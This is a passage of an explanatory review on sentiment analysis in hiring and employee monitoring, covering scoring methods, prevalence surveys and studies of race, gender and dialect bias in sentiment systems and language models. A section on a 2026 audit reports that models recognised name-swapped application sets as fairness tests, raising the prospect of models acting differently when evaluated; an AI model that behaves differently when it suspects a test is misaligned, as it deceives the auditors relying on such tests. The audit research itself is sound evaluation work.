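# Sentiment analysis in hiring and employee monitoring, and its fairness risks

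## What sentiment analysis is and where employers use it

Sentiment analysis is software that estimates how positive or negative a piece of language is. It was developed largely for customer reviews. Employers now apply it to job interview answers, staff-survey comments, workplace chat and calls with customers. They can use the scores to help decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss. If the software misreads some groups more often than others, those decisions can be unfair in ways that neither the employer nor the worker can easily see.

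In *Sentiment Analysis*, Mohammad (2020) dates the research field to the turn of the century, when researchers published several influential papers on automatically detecting whether a review was favourable. The underlying idea goes back to the 1950s, when the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues asked people to rate words on pairs of opposites such as heavy–light, strong–weak and good–bad. They found that the good–bad dimension, which psychologists now call valence, was the most prominent part of a word's associations. Some sentiment software gives a valence score, for example from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive) or from -1 to 1. Other tools give only a label of positive, neutral or negative.

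Emotion recognition is software that infers a named emotion, such as anger, from text, voice, face or body signals. Some laws, including the European Union's ban, limit the term to biometric data, meaning data from a person's body or bodily behaviour, such as face, voice or typing rhythm. When Atlantic journalist Ellen Cushing ran a product called MorphCast on her own face during a meeting with her boss, it rated her "amused", "determined" and "interested", and occasionally "impatient", according to The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*. A valence scale would reduce most of those ratings to one fairly high number, and it would score both anger and sadness low.

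Written text lacks the tone, pitch and emphasis by which people signal much of what they feel. Voice software can measure these directly, along with speaking pace, and video software can also analyse facial expressions. However, Mohammad notes that recent research has challenged the theory that basic emotions have universal facial expressions. For a phone call, software can analyse the sound itself, or speech recognition can turn the speech into text for a text scorer. Transcription introduces errors, which engineers measure by the word error rate, the number of word errors divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "My team is not great" and the transcript drops "not", the word error rate is 20% (one error in five words), and the meaning is reversed.

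### Three ways of scoring text

Suppose an employee writes in a staff survey, "The workload is insane but my team is great." A manager reading it would see a complaint and a compliment.

The simplest scoring method uses a list of words with weights fixed in advance. The software looks up each word and adds the weights. For example, if "insane" has a weight of -2, "great" has +3, and the other words have none, the comment scores +1, or mildly positive. Lists that people compile by hand tend to hold a few thousand words, while automatically generated ones can hold hundreds of thousands. The method's great advantage is that anyone can check where a score came from. In its review of the methods, *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) identifies the drawback as sensitivity to context. The total of +1 doesn't show that "insane" described the workload and "great" described the team. If "insane"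 had a weight of -3, the comment would score 0, the same as "The meeting is on Tuesday."

Designers can add rules for words like "but", though these can produce surprising scores. If a rule halves every weight before "but" and multiplies every weight after it by 1.5, the comment now scores +3.5. The reversed version, "My team is great but the workload is insane", scores -1.5, though it reports the same two facts. Someone must also decide which scores count as neutral. *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (2025), which ran three word lists over posts from online health forums, counted everything between -0.1 and 0.1 as neutral. A different cut-off would have changed how many people were counted as unhappy. Some unhappy comments also contain no listed word, such as Mohammad's example, "Another Monday, and another week working my tail off."

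A classifier learns from examples instead. People label a large set of texts as positive, neutral or negative, and a training program adjusts the classifier until its answers match the labels. It can learn that "insane" is negative next to "workload" and positive next to "discount". For the survey comment, it might return 60% positive, 10% neutral and 30% negative. If the employer's dashboard shows only the most likely label, it hides the workload complaint. It is also much harder to find out which words determined the result than it is with a word list. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* cites earlier research which found that the length and formality of a text also affect the scores of modern classifiers.

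A classifier is also less reliable when the text it meets at work differs from its training examples. *BurnRiSc* (2026), a study of burnout screening among open-source programmers, points out that classifiers trained on general English score "kill" and "execute" as negative, though programmers use them as ordinary commands. Retraining a classifier on labelled software-engineering text brought its F1 score to 0.889. (F1 combines the share of the classifier's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds; 1 is perfect.) But specialist training does not guarantee a high score, since other classifiers trained on software text had reached only 0.15 to 0.64 on positive and negative messages. Two classifiers can also disagree widely about the same text, so an employer's view of its workforce can depend on which product it buys. In *So Many Opinions, So Many LLMs* (2026), one classifier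 assigned the emotion "Love" to 20.8% of a set of open survey answers and another assigned it to 43.3%.

The newest method is to instruct a large language model, a general text model that takes its task in plain words. Such a model can answer "workload: negative; team: positive", which is what the employee meant, but only if the instruction asks for the sentiment on each topic. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) told its models to pick one label from negative, neutral and positive, an ordinary instruction that would again lose half of the employee's comment. The wording of the instruction can change the answer, and a model's explanation of a score may not describe how it reached that score. Language models are also not always more accurate than other methods. *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026) found that classifiers trained for the task did better than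 instructed language models on Turkish text.

Some difficulties come from the task itself, so better software will not remove them. People agree less about the emotion in a sentence than about its grammar. A text can also describe something bad without revealing how its author feels, and Mohammad explains that developers then have to decide whether to count the author as negative or neutral. For example, a safety officer might write, "A forklift hit a colleague this morning." If developers count such statements as negative, people whose job is to report problems will appear unhappier than other staff.

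### From application to exit interview

During a person's employment, a sentiment score can be attached to their name or averaged across their department, and the same score has different consequences in each case.

At the application stage, a sentiment score describes an individual applicant. SHRM, the American association of personnel managers, mentions finding "red flag" issues in applicants' materials as one use of language software, and the result can affect whether anyone reads further. Interview scores also describe individuals, and employers use them to help decide who gets an offer or, for existing staff, a promotion. *AI Barometer Part 3* (2021), a report on the UK government's website, described interview products that combined voice and image recognition with scoring of the answers. Their makers claimed the products could detect desirable qualities from posture and tone.

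Survey comments are usually scored by group. The software sorts comments by theme and averages their scores by team or site, and managers may use the results to justify changing a rota, a training course or a team leader. Averages protect individuals less than they seem to. In a team of four where three people's comments score 0.8 and one person's score 0.1, the average is 0.625, and the manager may be able to guess whose comments lowered it. Some employers also use comments to forecast who will resign, so the results are again about individuals.

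Passive listening means inferring staff mood from messages or calls made for other purposes, rather than asking employees. Tech Brew describes Aware, an add-on for the chat service Slack that monitors employees' messages for "sentiment and toxicity". Depending on how the employer sets up such a tool, it can produce a mood chart for a division or an alert about one sender. A consultant told SHRM about a client that found a lot of anxiety in one division's e-mails and responded with training and communication. An alert about an individual could instead start a disciplinary inquiry.

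Sentiment scoring is most focused on individual workers in customer calls, often in real time. In a union statement published by the office of US Senator Chuck Schumer, Salaam named three products, Cogito, CallMiner and XSell HiPER, whose makers claim to measure tone of voice, speaking pace and adherence to the script. The software coaches the agent during the call and sends flags to a manager's dashboard. Workers of colour had told the union that judgements of their empathy were biased, and workers also said the systems failed to recognise certain pronunciations. The fault they describe is plausible, but these are members' reports and include no measured error rate. The practice has spread beyond call centres. The Decoder mentions a Burger King pilot in which a headset chatbot rates employees' friendliness.

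Employers use call scores in very different ways. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* found that some used them only for coaching, which left workers free to ignore advice that made no sense, while others put them straight into performance evaluations, where the context of a bad call was often lost. Sean O'Brady, a call-centre researcher interviewed in *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026), says employers can search machine-made transcripts for every mistake by someone they already want to dismiss, and that even top performers make mistakes. His team also studied cases in Germany and Italy where employers are allowed to monitor only teams, not individuals, and he says managers there often agree with the restriction.

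Call scores can thus end up in the performance review. Software can also score what managers and colleagues write about someone, in which case the score applies to a person who did not write the text. Researchers at the University of Michigan School of Information read patent applications for emotion recognition at work and found that applicants said the technology could aid decisions including promotions, firings and task assignments. Patent applications describe what inventors hope to sell, and employers may never use the technology that way.

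An employee in an exit interview has little to lose except a reference or the chance of being rehired. Their answers can still count against a manager they name. When employers pool these answers with those of other leavers, the resulting group score can shape policy on pay or workload.

### How common these uses are

Reliable figures exist mainly for the monitoring of communications, and even those cover more than sentiment analysis. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers about 15 uses of software in management, including monitoring the "content or tone of conversations, calls or emails". *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a summary by TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, puts the share of firms doing this at 55% in the United States, 8% in Japan and 6% in the European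 countries surveyed. "Content or tone" covers keyword searches as well as valence scores, and the OECD's definition does not require AI, so the American figure is an upper estimate for sentiment analysis of staff communications. However, the same loose definition applied in the US and Europe, so it is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between them.

The European figure is higher when workers are asked. In the European Commission's AIM-WORK survey, 12% of EU workers said their employer monitors their calls or e-mails, according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. Both results can be right, because the Commission's survey covered every member state and counted any monitoring of calls or e-mails, whereas the OECD's covered France, Germany, Italy and Spain and asked about content or tone. Using the Commission's data, the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management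 and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports that 9% of EU workers face both digital monitoring of their computer-based activity and automated evaluation. This figure is more telling because, with both in place, a score from a message or a call could affect a worker's standing.

The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, showing that 11.8% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI to analyse written language for any purpose in 2025, and 7.2% used it for speech recognition. These figures are a rough ceiling for sentiment analysis of employees, since only some of these businesses will have used the technology on their own staff. The OECD's list has no entry for interviews, survey comments or exit interviews, so its survey cannot show how common sentiment scoring is in those settings.

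### Why employers want the scores

The most obvious reason employers use sentiment analysis is volume. A large company can receive hundreds of thousands of survey comments, more than its managers will read, and software can process them quickly. It also applies the same procedure to every comment, whereas two readers might judge the same comment differently. And an annual survey can reveal a problem up to a year late, while chat or call data can show a change within days. Berg and Johnston (2025) offer another reason in *AI in human resource management*. They write that personnel managers have long struggled to prove their worth to the firm, and that numbers help them do it. They cite a 2023 industry survey in which a third of organisations were prioritising AI and analytics in their personnel technology, yet fewer than half had got business value from their investments.

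Sentiment analysis scores how positive or negative a sentence is, but employers use the score to judge whether an applicant will be good at the job or whether a team is about to fall apart. If the score is a poor stand-in for these things, its consistency is worth little, because the software will make the same mistake every time.

### Wrong scores and unfair scores

A false positive is a person wrongly flagged. If a tool flags 20 of 200 employees as about to resign, and five of those 20 leave while everyone else stays, the other 15 flagged employees are false positives. They make up only 8% of the 195 employees who stayed, which seems low, but three-quarters of the names on the manager's list.

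American employers and regulators often start with the four-fifths rule when they compare groups. Under this rule of thumb, a group selected at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group may be suffering adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages the group whether or not anyone intended it. If 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women pass a scored interview, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, and the employer would need to explain the gap. If 42 women passed, the ratio would be 84%, which is above the threshold. The ratio is unstable when groups are small. With ten people in each group, a single candidate can move it from 80% to 60%. The rule also applies only to selections, so it is of little use for judging a mood chart drawn from chat messages.

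The rule also does not identify the cause of a gap. A scorer that classifies "kill" as hostile misjudges every programmer who types it, regardless of sex or mother tongue, so it is inaccurate without favouring some programmers over others. But if an employer compares programmers with the sales department, and the two departments differ in age or sex, the same error creates a gap in scores between age groups or between men and women.

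Bias against the writer means that the score changes with the writer's or speaker's dialect, first language or disability. "I am not agree with new rota" and "I don't agree with the new rota" express the same opinion, so any difference in their scores comes from the grammar. A writer's gender can also affect the score. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* bases the finding in its title on tests of word lists, trained classifiers and nine fairly small open language models. This error puts men at a disadvantage when an employer wants to offer help to people in distress, but benefits them when the employer is looking for discontented staff.

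A sentiment tool is biased about the people mentioned if its score depends on the group of the person a sentence describes. "Aisha runs tense meetings" should score the same as "Emily runs tense meetings". Researchers check for this bias with a paired-sentence test, which changes one detail, such as a name, and compares the scores. The danger is greatest in references and performance reviews, where one person writes and another bears the consequences. In interviews, surveys and chat, people mostly speak for themselves, so bias about how they express themselves matters more. A test that only swaps names can miss that bias because the writing style is the same in both sentences.

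## A test of 219 sentiment systems for race and gender bias

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), two researchers at the National Research Council Canada, ran a paired-sentence test on 219 entries to a sentiment-scoring competition. Earlier work had looked at only one or two systems at a time. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* reports that most entries scored a sentence slightly differently when the person in it changed from a man to a woman, or when a name common among African Americans replaced one common among European Americans. The entries predate today's large language models, and recent tests of those models have produced conflicting results.

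### The sentences and the competition

The researchers wrote eleven sentence templates. Seven contain an emotion word, as in "The conversation with Amanda was heartbreaking", and four are neutral, as in "I saw Amanda in the market." They filled each template with 60 names or phrases referring to a person. These were 20 first names common among African Americans, such as Ebony and Jamel, 20 common among European Americans, such as Amanda and Adam, and ten pairs of phrases such as "my mom" and "my dad". They also filled each emotional template with 20 emotion words, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness. Each emotional template therefore yields 60 × 20 = 1,200 sentences and each neutral one yields 60, for a total of 8,640. The researchers named this collection the Equity Evaluation Corpus and made it freely available.

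Entrants in the competition, SemEval-2018 Task 1, trained their systems on tweets that people had scored, then predicted scores between 0 and 1 for new tweets. The competition had separate tasks for valence and for the intensity of anger, fear, joy and sadness. Fifty teams made 219 submissions, so a team that entered every task counts several times. The organisers gave entrants the corpus as a second test set "of unknown origin" and revealed its purpose only after the competition, so nobody could tune a system for the bias test.

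For gender, the researchers compared the score for each female phrase with that for its male counterpart, and the average score for female names with that for male names. That gave eleven comparisons for each of 144 combinations of template and emotion word, or 1,584 per submission. For race, they compared the average scores for African American and European American names, which gave 144 comparisons. Averaging over many names limits the effect of any one unusual name.

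They then applied a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference within pairs is larger than the scatter of the differences would explain. Testing 219 submissions for both race and gender meant 438 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 22 would appear to show bias by chance even if every system were fair. They therefore used a Bonferroni correction, dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so a result counted as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05/438, or roughly 0.0001.

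### Which groups the systems scored higher

The table shows how many submissions consistently gave higher scores to each group.

| Task | Women higher | Men higher | No significant gender difference | African American names higher | European American names higher | No significant race difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
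| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Valence | 22 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Depending on the task, roughly 75% to 86% of submissions scored sentences about one gender higher. Most systems gave sentences about women higher scores for joy and valence, and sentences about men higher scores for fear. The results for race were more lopsided. On valence, the score closest to what employers buy, 29 of 36 submissions scored sentences with African American names lower and 4 scored them higher. Most systems also gave sentences with African American names higher scores for anger, fear and sadness. Kiritchenko and Mohammad point out that this matches a common stereotype.

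The differences were small on average. In the submissions with a significant gender bias, they averaged 0.03 or less on the scale from 0 to 1. The race differences were smaller still: in the 29 submissions that scored African American names lower on valence, the average drop was 0.011. The largest difference the researchers report for a single pair is 0.34, which they give with the gender results. (One very weak system, which they left off their plots, had differences covering the whole scale.)

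A submission with no significant difference was not necessarily fairer. The 12 such submissions on the anger task scored women higher by an average of 0.042 in some pairs and men higher by 0.043 in others. These differences were about twice as large as those in the submissions with a significant bias, but they cancelled out. Most of the systems without a significant bias were also poor at scoring real tweets. They could make a larger error in scoring a person than a consistently biased system would, although the person's group would not predict the direction of the error.

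The researchers could not establish where the bias came from. Their simple baseline system, which learned only from the individual words in the training tweets, showed small gender differences, so the tweets must carry some bias. Its race differences were tiny, however, and on valence they slightly favoured African American names, the reverse of most entries. The tweets alone therefore do not explain the results of the 29 submissions. Many teams had added ready-made emotion word lists or components trained on other large collections of text, and these are plausible sources of bias, though a different learning method can also strengthen or reverse a bias in the same data.

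### What a small shift does at a cut-off

An average difference of 0.03 looks negligible on a mood chart. It can matter much more if an employer applies a pass mark.

Suppose an employer scores interview answers for valence and invites back everyone who scores at least 0.60. In one group, scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so 15.9% pass. A second group gives equally positive answers, but the software scores each of them 0.03 lower, so only 9.7% pass. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.61, well below the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

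If the shift is 0.01, 13.6% of the second group pass and the ratio is 0.86. The employer meets the four-fifths rule, although 23 people per thousand fail because of the software. Under these assumptions, the ratio falls below 0.80 if the shift exceeds about 0.014.

The pass mark also matters. With the same shift of 0.03 but a pass mark of 0.70, the ratio drops to 0.47, because few people score that high and a small shift removes a large share of them. A wider spread of scores raises the ratio. If the standard deviation were 0.20 and the pass mark 0.60, a shift of 0.03 would give a ratio of 0.84, which passes. An employer therefore cannot tell from the size of a bias alone whether it will produce adverse impact.

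The average race difference on valence was 0.011, close to the milder version of the example. The gender difference was larger, averaging 0.023 among the 22 submissions that favoured women, in the pairs where women scored higher. Both averages leave out the pairs in which the difference ran the other way, so the overall shift was smaller. A shift of 0.03 is at the top of the range of average shifts the researchers measured.

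I chose the distribution and pass mark to illustrate the arithmetic, so the example is not a finding about any employer. An employer might combine the score with other evidence or not use a pass mark. The measured shifts also come from very short sentences, in which one name is a large part of the text. A single name might hardly matter in a five-minute interview answer, but Kiritchenko and Mohammad note that longer texts can contain several words associated with gender, which might add up to a bigger effect.

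### What the sentences leave out

The corpus tests for bias about the people a text mentions, so the 2018 results apply more directly to references and performance reviews than to interviews. A test for bias against the writer would instead vary the writer's dialect or first language.

The entries were research systems trained on tweets, not employers' products. The competition asked them to estimate the tweeter's state of mind, but a test sentence such as "My daughter feels devastated" describes someone else's feelings. Both sentences in a pair have this mismatch, so the comparison is still fair, but the size of the difference may not be the same in software trained on survey comments or interview answers. The corpus also covers only two racial groups and two genders.

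The sentences are artificial. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, a 2025 survey, describes the corpus as a stress test, not a picture of real populations. Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025), in *BTC-SAM*, cite earlier research in which small changes to a template considerably changed the measured bias, even though the template's meaning stayed the same. They had language models write more varied test sentences, and some of the paraphrases revealed biases that the plainer sentences had missed.

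In that project, between 78% and 93% of the first sentences the model wrote were positive, so the researchers had to instruct it to write negative versions too. Some sentences did not mention the intended group, such as one about a confident CEO whose gender was never stated. Template sentences are dull, but a tester knows exactly what differs between the two sentences in a pair.

### From sentiment systems to language models

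Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025), in *No LLM is Free From Bias*, gave the same 8,640 sentences to four small open language models and asked each to rate the intensity of the emotion from 1 to 100. All four rated it marginally higher for women. The direction of the racial difference varied by model. Mistral-7B consistently rated emotion higher for European American names, while a Phi model rated it marginally higher for African American names. The researchers compared averages without the significance tests used in the 2018 study, so some of these small differences may be due to chance. The sentences had also been public for years, so the models may have been trained on them.

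In hate speech detection, a related task, an accurate model can still be sensitive to the group a text mentions. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four language models on this task and changed only the group named in each hateful sentence. All four models scored above 95% on a balanced measure of accuracy, but changing the group reversed the classification in 10.5% of the sentence templates for the most sensitive model and 0.9% for the least sensitive.

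Most of the recent name-swap tests, however, examine language models' hiring decisions instead of sentiment scores. They are relevant to the 2018 question because they use the same method and because an employer can now use one model to read an application, describe the applicant and recommend what to do.

### An audit that found no bias surviving correction

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, investigated whether how an auditor poses the question determines the result. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side. If the same reversal occurred in hiring, two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

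The researchers sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, and two whose weights anyone can download, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. The requests covered hiring, lending and medical triage, with a smaller set repeating the charitable-aid study. For each of the three main fields, the researchers took 12 profiles without names and gave each one 40 names, chosen to signal four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked sets of four applications, with ties allowed.

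A request to rank four identical applications under four different names looks like a test, so the researchers also built disguised sets in which the four applications differed in quality. Across many sets, they rotated the names so that each group appeared equally often at each quality level and each place in the list. They built placebo sets in the same way, but with names from only one group, to measure how large a difference the method would produce by chance.

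The main analysis compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White applicants, and women with men, in three fields and three formats, for a total of 36 planned comparisons. None showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, applications with Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale than those with White names (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092). This hints at a slight advantage, but the difference was not significant after the correction. In the yes-or-no decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, against an overall approval rate of 56%, and its confidence interval included zero.

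To check whether their null result came from a test too weak to detect bias, the researchers planted artificial biases in the triage rankings. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from zero. After seeing their first results, they added 3,000 hiring rankings, which let them rule out a penalty against Black names of more than 0.052 of a rank position. The lending and triage rankings were less precise, and a penalty there as large as the one in the charitable-aid study remains possible.

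#### When the model recognises the test

In a separate session, the researchers showed each model a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. When the four applications were identical except for names signalling race, the models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list every time. Without a list, they described it that way 89% of the time. The models also ranked all four applicants equally in every such set.

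The models tied applications just as consistently when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood as when it was race, and they called those sets fairness tests equally often. The ties therefore don't show that the models hid a racial preference once they recognised the test. The instructions also allowed ties, so ranking otherwise identical applications equally was a correct answer. These sets provide no evidence of how a model would treat applicants who differ in the ordinary ways, so only the disguised sets could be used for the ranking results.

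The disguise seems to have worked, although the evidence depends on how the question was asked. Models answering in their own words identified only 2% of the disguised sets as fairness tests. With the list of options, they classified 70% of the disguised sets as fairness tests, but also 74% of the placebo sets, which contained no contrast between groups, so the list itself probably suggested the answer.

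Other features of the audit mattered about as much as the names. Applicants listed first gained 0.11 of a rank position. In standardised units, this was nearly twice the largest demographic difference, but the data were too imprecise to show that it was really larger. When the researchers reworded the rating instruction in two ways, Black names at first seemed to score about 0.4 points lower than White names. The researchers then found that their sampling schedule had mistakenly paired the Black names with weaker applications. In a fair comparison, the rewording made almost no difference.

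Mistakes like this can remain in a published test set. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that an existing collection of supposedly matched prompts described 60-year-old military recruits in terms ranging from "young" to "elderly", depending on their race and gender. A model that responded to those words would appear to be responding to the recruit's race or gender.

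### Why other studies do find differences

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, also changed only names and did find gaps. They asked 14 models to answer yes or no on whether to call each applicant back, using about 6,000 real job advertisements and 24,024 pairs of applications per model. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92. Every later model either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most later models also favoured women. The researchers suggest that changes in how companies train models after the initial stage explain the reversal, but they tested only one model from 2023, so they cannot show that its age was the cause.

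Qwen3.5-397B appears in both studies, so newer models do not fully explain why Vohra and Ravikiran found no effect. Gao and colleagues found that this model favoured Black names by 1.04 points. A likelier explanation is that Vohra and Ravikiran's test was too imprecise. They averaged five models, so a one-point gap in one of them would move the average by only 0.2 points, less than half of what their yes-or-no test could reliably detect. A name can also tip a decision only when the application is borderline, and their 12 hiring profiles may include few such cases.

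An audit's result can also depend on the kind of answer the auditor asks for. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in versions that signalled different genders and racial or ethnic groups. Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%. One of the five was a DeepSeek model, whereas a different DeepSeek model in the callback study favoured women by 2.12 points. The two studies used different model versions and instructions, so their results aren't directly comparable, but a model could plausibly select women for callbacks more often and still suggest paying them less.

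Part of the salary gap came from how the candidates were described. The male and female versions differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in descriptions, such as "decisive" for a man and "empathetic" for a woman. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, the researchers varied these separately. The male-coded descriptions raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and assigned recruiter role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. Changing names alone would therefore produce a smaller difference, or none.

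Keita and colleagues also measured the sentiment of the models' short recommendations. On a scale from -1 to 1, the male and female versions differed by less than 0.01 on average. Almost all of the recommendations were strongly positive, which left the score little room to vary. An employer who checked only whether they were equally positive would have missed the difference in salary estimates.

### When the average hides changed decisions

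The cut-off example assumed that software scores one group consistently lower, but decisions can also change when the group averages are nearly equal. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) generated almost a million résumé summaries with four language models, changing only the applicant's name. The summaries' average sentiment differed by less than 0.01 between groups. The researchers then had two models rate each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10 from the summaries, and counted how often one version of an applicant would pass a given mark while another failed.

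With a pass mark of 6, this happened in 4.4% of pairs when the judging model read the whole summary, and in 8.8% to 10.2% when it read only the sentence assessing the applicant's suitability. No group consistently lost out in those judgements, so neither the four-fifths rule nor a legally required bias audit that compares only selection rates would detect that an applicant could pass or fail because of a name.

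Much of this instability had little to do with the names themselves. In 72% to 88% of cases where changing the name greatly altered the assessing sentence, running the same name twice with the same résumé and job produced a similarly large change. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in software that ranks résumés by their similarity to a job advertisement. Changing the race or gender signalled by a name pushed a résumé out of the top five nearly half the time, but swapping the name for another from the same group had a very similar effect. One model dropped 73% of its top five résumés when the researchers replaced line breaks with spaces.

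A name-swap test therefore needs a comparison with swaps inside the same group, or it will count general instability as racial or gender bias. As a simple additional check, Nghiem and colleagues suggest running each application twice under the same name and sending those with differing results to a human reviewer. This would catch many arbitrary decisions without requiring the employer to know anyone's race or gender. However, a system that marks a group down by the same amount every time produces the same result on both runs, so the check would miss a steady shift like the one in the 29 valence submissions of 2018.

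## Lower scores for dialect, second-language and disability-related text

Name-swap tests cannot detect bias against the writer, so researchers test for it by scoring two versions of a message with the same meaning. In such tests, language models from the past few years often give a message in African American English a different sentiment label from its standard English version, and they rate its writer as less professional. There is less evidence on second-language writers, and it is older. For disabled people, the best-documented problem is that sentiment classifiers score the words for many disabilities as negative.

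### Why the same meaning gets a different score

Some words are missing from a tool's word list or rare in its training data. Mohammad notes that social media posts contain many spellings that are not in any dictionary. For example, a tweet collected for *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) has "ion" for "I don't". A tool whose word list lacks "ion" will miss the negation and score "ion like the new rota" as positive.

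Unfamiliar grammar can cause the same kind of error. African American English has consistent rules, one of which lets two negative words express a single negation. "Ain't nobody unhappy here" means that nobody is unhappy. A tool that gives "unhappy" a weight of -2 and reverses the sign for each negative word would change the score to +2 for "ain't" and back to -2 for "nobody", so a contented comment would score as a complaint.

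A common word can also have a different meaning for some writers. "Bad" can be praise in African American English, and a Spanish speaker who calls a manager "sensible" may mean "sensitive".

If the annotators who labelled a classifier's training examples did not know a dialect and mistook joking for anger, the classifier learns to make the same mistake. It will still look accurate when its developers test it against labels from the same annotators. Annotators' culture also affects their labels. Mohammad gives the example of alcohol, which people in some parts of the world view much more negatively than others do, so annotators from different countries might disagree about a comment praising the drinks at a staff party.

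Many language models get extra training in which a second program, called a reward model, rates their answers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences on African American texts than on mainstream ones, and often scored the mainstream version higher. A language model could pick up this pattern during training, though the finding is about reward models, not sentiment scores.

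Some words used to describe people, such as "deaf" and "depression", often appear near negative words in the text that models learn from. A model may therefore score "I'm deaf and I love this team" lower than "I'm tall and I love this team".

### Matched tweets in two dialects

The best-known experiment on dialect tested judgements of character and employability, not sentiment. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted a 1960s method in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a standard English translation. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation replaced "be" with "am". The researchers put each version into a prompt that did not mention race, such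 as "A person who says '…' tends to be", and compared how likely a language model was to continue with each adjective on a list.

The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4. The adjectives GPT-4 linked most strongly to texts in African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". An auditor who only asked about the group by name would have missed the negative associations with the dialect.

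The researchers also had the models match the writers to occupations. The jobs most associated with standard English included psychologist, professor and economist, and those most associated with African American English included cook, soldier and guard. The strength of the association explained about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige.

Larger models processed the dialect better but produced stronger stereotypes about its speakers. Training on human feedback made GPT-3.5 more positive than its predecessor when African Americans were mentioned explicitly, but the researchers found no significant change in its response to the dialect. They suggest that developers had been removing open racism from their models without checking for racism in responses to dialect.

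A model that rates a writer lower when only the wording changes is biased against the writer. It could correctly label "I be so happy" as positive and still rate the writer as rude, so an employer that uses one model for both sentiment scores and applicant ratings needs to test each separately.

### Dialect tests on newer models

The models Hofmann and colleagues tested are now several generations old, but studies from 2025 and 2026 still find the bias in later ones. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate each tweet in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The models rated the African American English versions lower on intelligence, politeness and articulation, and higher on aggression. The gaps widened when the models rated both versions side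 by side. Asking a model to rank a shortlist may therefore give a more biased result than asking it to rate each applicant alone.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) covered 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. Every model rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated, and both differences were statistically significant in all 19. Every model also rated the writers as less hireable and the texts as angrier, but the hireability gap was significant in only 14 models and the anger gap in only 9. The bias was much more consistent when dialect signalled race than when a name did. This may help explain why Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, which changed only names, found no difference that remained significant after correction.

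In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), ten models linked both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative adjectives in a housing context. Standard Nigerian English, which is prestigious in Nigeria, did better than American English in some contexts. The models seem to respond to a variety's social standing, not simply to how foreign or unusual it is.

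#### Sentiment labels

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested sentiment analysis directly and on a larger scale. The researchers had a Gemini model translate 17,479 tweets from African American English into standard English, then back. Six open models labelled all three versions positive, neutral or negative. If a model gave the original and the back-translation the same label, the translation had probably preserved the meaning, so a different label for the standard English version probably reflected the dialect.

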